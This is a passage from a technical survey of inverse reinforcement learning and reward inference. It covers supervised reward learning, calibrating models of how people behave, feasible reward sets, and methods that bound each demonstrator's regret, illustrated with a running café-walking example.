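The full robot experiments used 12.8 million labels, and training a policy afterwards took millions of steps in the environment. For reaching, the researchers trained one policy that takes the task description as an input, so the same training can serve many goals. For picking and placing, they trained a new policy for each task.

All this practice makes errors in the reward more harmful because, as with rewards learned from rankings, a policy learns to reach states whose reward is mistakenly high. If the labels for the cafés covered only the main streets, the network might give some back alley a reward of 10, and the machine would go there and stay. Schwarzer and colleagues report failures of this kind where the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might explore.

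Performance suffered most on picking and placing, where the reward combines a large bonus for success with small rewards for approaching and grasping the object. The network reduced its squared error mainly by getting the bonus right, and policies trained on the result often never learned to grasp. The researchers improved the results by changing the mix of labelled states during training. A fifth of those states came from a programmed expert carrying objects to random places, so getting labels where they mattered required a machine that could already do the task. The researchers suggest collecting further labels in the states that a policy visits while it trains, or keeping the policy close to states that have labels.

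Schwarzer and colleagues avoided exploitable rewards by training one variant to predict the position of the goal and another to predict the best action in each state. With only 80 training tasks, the variant that predicts goals scored 0.93 on reaching and 0.76 on picking and placing, while the variant that predicts rewards scored 0.81 and 0.50 with the largest number of labels. But labelling goals requires someone to know already that a position is the only difference between tasks, and a programmed expert then has to turn the predicted position into actions. Predicting actions requires someone who knows the best action in the robot's action space. The resulting policy also becomes outdated when the environment changes, whereas an inferred reward can be used to train a new one.

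### The same demonstrator in training and in use

Learning from tasks with known rewards removes the need to assume how people behave, but it does assume that they behave the same way in training and in use. Suppose a network trained on neighbours with a discount factor of 0.5 learns to associate 7 walks in 10 to the far café with a reward of 7.39. If a newcomer with a discount factor of 0.9 walks in the same way, the true reward is only 2.28, and on a long enough route the machine will recommend the far café when the near one is better for the newcomer. More data from the neighbours would only increase the network's confidence in the wrong answer.

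Training on both kinds of people avoids this fault but brings back some of the ambiguity. If the walks don't show which kind the newcomer is, the best prediction is an average over both. Each kind of person the designer adds for safety can make the inference less precise.

Even one person may not behave consistently. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models the demonstrations someone gives before and after a robot draws their attention to a neglected part of the task. The reward is the same for both, but each has its own settings for how carefully the person attends to each feature. A model calibrated on the careful demonstrations could misread the careless ones. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across tasks, but they call this assumption very strong because people probably have different habits and rules of thumb for different tasks.

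### Labels from people

Research on learned planners and supervised reward inference has used only programmed demonstrators and rewards from a simulator. A few smaller studies have calibrated a behaviour model on real people by giving them a goal. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) estimates one number for each person, the reliability β of the Boltzmann model. Seven volunteers steered through a grid world with slippery controls. For each of five assigned rewards, they gave five demonstrations and made five choices between pairs of trajectories. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and used it to infer the fifth. The fitted β worked better than the usual default of β = 1 with demonstrations, but made little difference with comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

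The calibration matters most when people are less reliable than the default β implies, because too high a β makes the observer trust each choice too much. For the walker with rewards of 1 and 2.28, a walk to the near café has a probability of 0.30 at β = 1 but only about 1 in 70 at β = 5, so a single slip would count heavily against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when β is uncertain.

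β is a single number and can't capture every bias. In simulations, fitting it helped with short-sighted demonstrators but not with ones who overrated the chance of good outcomes, for whom the best value of β varied from one reward to another. Even where fitting β helped, it often did much worse than an observer who knew the true bias.

MIND MELD, the method in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021), learns a more detailed description of each person. People correct a robot's driving in calibration tasks for which the researchers know the right corrections, and the method learns how each person's corrections tend to differ from the right ones. It improved the corrections, but it must first be trained on a group of people. It also assumes that each calibration task has a single best solution, such as the shortest path to a goal.

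These studies suggest that calibration is practical on a small scale. Each of Reddy and colleagues' players made 45 unassisted landings. At that rate, it would take more than 2,800 people to produce the 128,000 demonstrations in the full supervised experiments, or about 180 people for a set of 80 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Labelling the states would add almost no work, because once the experimenter has written down the reward for an assigned task, a program can compute it for any number of states.

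That shortcut isn't available for people's own goals, because nobody can write down the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest estimating the labels from occasional ratings, comparisons or facial expressions. Such labels would contain errors, and the network would learn any that were systematic.

Learning from assigned tasks also depends on people adopting the goal they are given. Ghosal and colleagues describe their calibration as assuming that one can "incept" a reward into someone's head. A volunteer may be bored, or may care more about looking competent than about the score. In all these studies, the test tasks were assigned too. Someone who steers carefully towards a coloured square for an experimenter may still put off writing their own paper until the last day, and no study here has measured how well a model of people's behaviour on assigned tasks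 predicts how they pursue their own goals.

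## Keeping every reward that fits several imperfect demonstrators, from 2021

From 2021, researchers studied methods that keep every reward function the evidence allows and leave the choice among them for later. These methods don't need a full account of how people behave. A driving instructor, for example, may be unable to explain how a pupil makes decisions but still know roughly how far the pupil's driving falls short. That judgement is too vague to identify a single reward function, but it rules out many.

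Keeping every reward that fits the demonstrators makes it possible to check whether the choice among them affects what a machine should do. If the same café is best under every reward in the set, the machine can go there without knowing which reward is right. A rule that picks one reward may add preferences that didn't come from the demonstrators, as when Ng and Russell's program gave the near café a negative reward.

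### The feasible reward set

For an optimal demonstrator, the *feasible reward set* consists of all reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's inequalities already described it implicitly. As *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) recounts, Alberto Metelli and others defined the set explicitly in 2021 and proved the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate it. Every reward in the set has the form

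R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − c(s, a),

where V is a function of the state, and c is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the others. The terms with V are potential shaping. The cost c is what the demonstrator would lose by taking another action. Watching someone who always goes to the far café shows only that the cost of going near is at least zero.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how hard the set is to estimate. They count an estimate as accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set lies within ε of one in the estimated set, and the other way round. Their learner can pick any state and sample both what the demonstrator does there and where each action leads. Even so, in the worst case the number of samples has to grow in proportion to

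H³SA(S + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of the task and δ the permitted chance of failure. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. When there are many states, doubling their number roughly quadruples the samples.

Extra assumptions about the reward can make the estimated set of feasible rewards unstable. Suppose someone always picks a café with a 51 per cent chance of a sunny table over one with a 50 per cent chance, and only the table matters. Every feasible reward then ranks sun at least as high as shade. If the observer's estimate of the first chance is 49 per cent, every feasible reward ranks shade at least as high as sun. Metelli and colleagues show that such large changes can happen if the reward is assumed to depend only on the state, if it is assumed to stay the same over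 time, or if the best action is assumed to be better than the others by a minimum margin. If the only restriction is on the size of the rewards, a small error in the data causes only a small error in the set.

### Grading rewards in large worlds

A sample requirement that grows with the square of the number of states is useless for continuous problems. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) examined whether it helps to assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features, which is enough to make ordinary reinforcement learning efficient in very large worlds. The number of samples of the demonstrator's behaviour still has to grow at least in proportion to the number of states, because the features don't reveal what the demonstrator does in unsampled states. This dependence disappears if the learner already knows the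 demonstrator's whole policy.

The proposed solution is to grade each reward by the demonstrator's regret under it. Suppose a person values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad soup at −1, and so always takes the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup is nearly right, and gives a regret of only 0.01. A reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup gives a regret of 2. The feasible set excludes both rewards without distinguishing between them. Some bad rewards still get a good grade, though. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also gives a regret of 0.01.

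CATY-IRL first explores the environment without using a reward. For each candidate reward, it then estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and the demonstrator's return from the demonstrations. It accepts the candidate if the difference between the two is below a threshold. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with H³k/ε², regardless of the number of states. But someone has to propose the candidates, and the 2024 paper contains proofs but no experiments.

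*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extended the method, with the same rates, to demonstrators whose regret lies in a known range. It also covered fixed recordings without exploration, but only for finite sets of states, so the guarantee for continuous states still depends on access to the environment.

### Estimating each person's skill

Some demonstrators of a task are usually better than others, and the observer may not know which. One approach is to estimate their skill from the same data. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) learned a single policy together with each demonstrator's expertise in each state, so a chess player's moves could count for more in openings than in endgames. The method did better than its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average.

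Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) also estimate a reward in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. In their model, demonstrator i acts on a distorted reward R + e_i and chooses actions with reliability β_i. The method fits the shared reward R, the distortions and the reliabilities together by maximum likelihood. Each step shifts R towards whatever the demonstrators collect more of than the model predicts, with more weight given to the more reliable demonstrators.

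The method builds on IQ-Learn. With recordings from three unreliable simulated players of Lunar Lander, each with a distorted goal, it earned 1.34 times the best player's return, while IQ-Learn alone earned 0.81 times that return. On Space Invaders, when recordings of people, which had different colours and frame rates, were added to those of a trained agent, the new method's score rose from 768 to 910, while IQ-Learn's stayed at about 755.

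The data don't determine which part of people's apparent wishes is the shared reward and which part is distortion. The demonstrations are just as likely if the shared reward is zero and each person's distortion explains everything they do. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large distortions. Let d be the far café's advantage on the doorstep, 0.81 r_F − r_N, and suppose three equally reliable walkers act as if d were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A squared penalty then makes the shared value 0.5, their average. That is a good estimate if the distortions cancel out, but it is too low if everybody undervalues the far café. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that their method recovers the true reward.

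### An expert and some amateurs

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, returned to the feasible set and asked what less skilled demonstrators could reveal about it. A racing team, for instance, can watch its test drivers and trainees as well as its professionals. Poiani and colleagues assume one optimal demonstrator and others whose regret stays below known limits.

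An optimal walker who always goes far shows that d is at least 0. A walker who always goes near, and loses at most 0.2 by doing so, shows that d is at most 0.2. If r_N is 1 and the streets give no reward, r_F is then between 1.23 and 1.48. When roadworks lengthen the far route to four steps, the far café is worth at most 0.97, so the near café is the better choice under every reward function that fits both walkers. The optimal walker alone would not be enough to establish this, because that walker's choices set no upper limit on r_F.

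In general, each additional demonstrator puts linear limits on the values of c in the formula above, but only for actions that this demonstrator takes and the optimal one avoids. The limits are tight if the demonstrator takes those actions often and still loses little. For a walker who goes near one morning in ten, the same limit of 0.2 implies only that d is at most 2. Rare actions also take more samples to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the problem is never easier with additional demonstrators than with one.

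### Doing without the expert

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator altogether. Each demonstrator i comes with a declared bound b_i on their regret, and a reward R stays in the set if

(best possible return under R) − (return of demonstrator i under R) ≤ b_i for every i.

Checking this seems to require planning for each candidate reward, but a linear program can handle the planning and the bounds together. It adds an unknown value V(s) for each state and requires

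V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for every state and action.

Any such V is at least as high as the true optimal values, so if the bounds hold with V in place of the best possible return, they also hold with the best possible return itself. All these conditions are linear in R and V, and the same V works for all the demonstrators.

The walker who goes far 7 times in 10 has a declared bound of 0.3. If d is positive, this walker loses 0.3d per walk on average by sometimes going near, so d can be at most 1. If d is negative, the walker loses 0.7|d| per walk on average by going far, so d can be no lower than −0.43. A second person always goes far and has a bound of 0.1. This person loses nothing if d is positive and |d| per walk if d is negative, which raises the lower limit on d to −0.1. With r_N fixed at 1, r_F must lie between 1.11 and 2.47.

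A bound on regret is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed, because dividing all rewards by 100 also divides everyone's regret by 100. The café example fixes the scale through r_N. Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards. The set shrinks exactly when the bound on the new demonstrator's regret is lower than the largest regret that demonstrator could have under any reward still in the set. For the second walker, that largest regret was 0.43, so a bound of 0.1 shrank the set. A third walker who goes far 9 times in 10 could have a regret of at most 0.1 under the remaining rewards, so only a bound below 0.1 would shrink the set again.

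Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If the earlier demonstrators have visited n state–action pairs and the new one spends a share α of their discounted time on other pairs, any bound below α/n on the new demonstrator's loss shrinks the set of rewards. The proof uses a reward of 1/n on every visited pair and 0 elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, while the new one loses α/n. With 100 visited pairs and a fifth of the time spent on new ones, any bound below 0.002 is enough.

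### Two guarantees

The aim is to recover the rewards under which the truly best policy, which nobody has demonstrated, is optimal. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as this policy's largest regret under any reward in the set. With both walkers, the error is 0.1 if the best policy is always to go far. Both guarantees assume that the declared bounds exclude none of the target rewards.

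The first guarantee limits the error to

(distance from the best policy's behaviour) + (declared bound),

where one may use any single demonstrator or any weighted average of them, and distance means the total difference in how often they take each action in each state. The second walker behaves exactly as the best policy does, so the distance is 0 and the limit is 0.1. The limit can never be lower than the smallest declared bound, so this guarantee is useful only if somebody is nearly optimal.

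The second guarantee doesn't need such a person. Suppose a walk has two junctions, and the correct turn at each is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one. Ann takes the correct turn only at the first junction and Ben only at the second, so each loses 0.5, which is exactly the bound declared for each of them. Now suppose a false reward matches the true one at the second junction but makes the wrong turn at the first better by 0.1. Under this reward, Ann loses 0.1 at the first junction and 0.5 at the second. The total of 0.6 exceeds her bound, so the false reward is ruled out even though neither walker is close to optimal.

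The theorem turns this into a condition on every false reward under which the best policy has regret above some tolerance δ. For each one, some demonstrator's regret under a correct reward must be within δ of the declared bound, and moving from that correct reward to the false one must favour the best policy over that demonstrator. The demonstrator's regret under the false reward then exceeds the bound. If the condition holds for all such rewards, the remaining error is at most δ.

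Good coverage alone doesn't meet this condition. Ann and Ben each lose 0.5 under a reward that reverses both preferences, so that reward stays in the set. A third walker who takes the correct turn 7 times in 10 at both junctions would exclude it, because this walker loses 0.3 under the true reward and 0.7 under the reversed one. But the bound has to be below 0.7, and the person declaring it must know that.

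### How averages and rankings can fail

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum entropy and ranking estimators can keep a constant error even when the first guarantee makes the error of their own method arbitrarily small. For maximum entropy, the counterexample has one good demonstrator and many bad ones. Suppose one walker goes far 99 times in 100, with a bound of 0.01, and nine others always go near, each with a bound of 1. If d can only range from −1 to 1, the bounds leave it between −0.01 and 1. But a maximum entropy fit with temperature 1 for every walker puts d at −1, because fewer than a tenth of the walks go far.

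Giving the good walker a higher reliability only increases the number of bad walkers needed to outvote the good one. The proof assumes these reliabilities are fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which learns them.

The ranking counterexample has three options and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best option, two nearly always take the second, and the fourth always takes the third. The data rank each of the first three above the fourth but don't rank them against one another. The loss used by T-REX then gives all the reward to the second option, because the higher-ranked demonstrator nearly always takes it in two of the three comparisons. If the data also ranked the best demonstrator above the two mediocre ones, the same loss would give all the reward to the best option.

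### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals that carry the agent elsewhere. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single portal, a different one each time. Every demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The figures are the best policy's regret under the reward that each method selected, averaged over 20 random maps:

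| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case, no demonstrator knew more than one portal in 20. Maximum entropy fits the pooled behaviour, in which nearly all demonstrators ignore any given portal, so adding demonstrators hardly helps. It also treated all demonstrators as equally reliable, so a method that estimates each one's skill might have done better in the first case.

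For large problems, Kim and colleagues replace the linear program with neural networks trained on recordings, with a penalty for violating the constraints. They tried this on a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose task was to answer arithmetic questions by writing a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name in 63.7 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than guessing.

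The bounds may not be the only reason for this. To select a reward from the set, the method also used a deliberately bad example for each question, in which every tool name was "unknown". The demonstrators made the same mistake, so the method had information about their errors that the maximum entropy baseline lacked.

### Where the bounds come from

Someone has to specify the bounds, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this information may not be available. They suggest treating unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But performance is difficult to measure when the reward is unknown. Testing people on tasks with assigned rewards could provide estimates of the bounds, if they fall short by similar amounts when pursuing their own goals. A racing team can compare lap times, but the differences reflect differences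 in reward only if speed is all that counts.

A bound that is too loose leaves the set larger than necessary, but one that is too tight can permanently remove the true reward, as a bound of 0.1 would for the walker whose regret is 0.19. Adding demonstrators cannot restore it, because each one can only remove rewards.

The mistake doesn't produce a contradiction either, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal and so satisfies any combination of bounds, however wrong. The set of rewards is therefore never empty, but as the bounds tighten, it shrinks towards rewards that don't distinguish between policies. Kim and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments, so the results don't show how much a bad choice would hurt.

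Loose bounds have an advantage when errors are systematic. The near café is worth 2 and the far one 5, and the walker who always gives in at the near café's door loses 2.05 from that point. Any bound of at least 2.05 keeps the true reward, which a Boltzmann model would gradually rule out. But the set of rewards also keeps every reward under which the near café is better, and observing a hundred walkers with the same weakness and bound would leave the set unchanged.

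### Picking one reward

With the original two walkers, r_F lies between 1.11 and 2.47. If roadworks stretch the far route to four steps, the far café is worth between 0.73 and 1.62, while the near one is worth 1. The far café is then worth more than the near one under some rewards in the set and less under others, so a machine needs a way to choose.

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three approaches. The first is to pick any reward from the set and hope it is right. The second is to guard against the worst case, which here favours the far café, since going far risks a loss of 0.27 and going near risks a loss of 0.62. The third is to plan with the set's *centroid*, its mean reward. If all values of r_F in the range count equally, the far café is worth 1.17 on average, and this approach favours it too.

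In larger problems, it is less clear what should count equally. If all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, some policies are more likely than others to be optimal, even before any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values and costs that rewards produce, instead of the rewards themselves. For a single optimal demonstrator, the centroid is then 1 for the action they take in each visited state and 0 for the other actions. For a single demonstrator who follows maximum causal entropy, it is the logarithm of the action's probability.

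These centroids can be computed without a simulator and from little data. If an optimal demonstrator visits 100 states, and the rarest appears in one trajectory in 20, about 152 sufficiently long trajectories give the exact centroid with 95 per cent confidence. But the centroids transfer poorly in cases like the café. The first formula is the reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. The second is the function AIRL learns before splitting it in two, so it favours setting off for the far café however long the route becomes. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the movement controls in simulations, the resulting policies largely repeated the demonstrator's actions.

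Kim and colleagues instead pick the reward that maximizes the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a bad baseline policy. If the baseline chooses between the cafés by coin toss, this selects the largest possible d, which makes r_F 2.47, the top of its range. This choice avoids indifference but exaggerates the preference, much as Ng and Russell's margin did.

They also consider requiring a minimum penalty, or margin, for actions that no demonstrator took. A policy that spends a share m of its time on such actions has a regret of at least m times the margin, minus the smallest declared bound. A margin smaller than that bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy has any regret.

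Comparisons can reduce the need for such rules, because they add linear constraints. Suppose someone knows that the second walker does better than the first by at least 0.1. The difference between them is 0.3d, so d must be at least 0.33 and r_F at least 1.65. On the four-step route, the far café is then worth at least 1.08, and it is the best choice under every reward left in the set.
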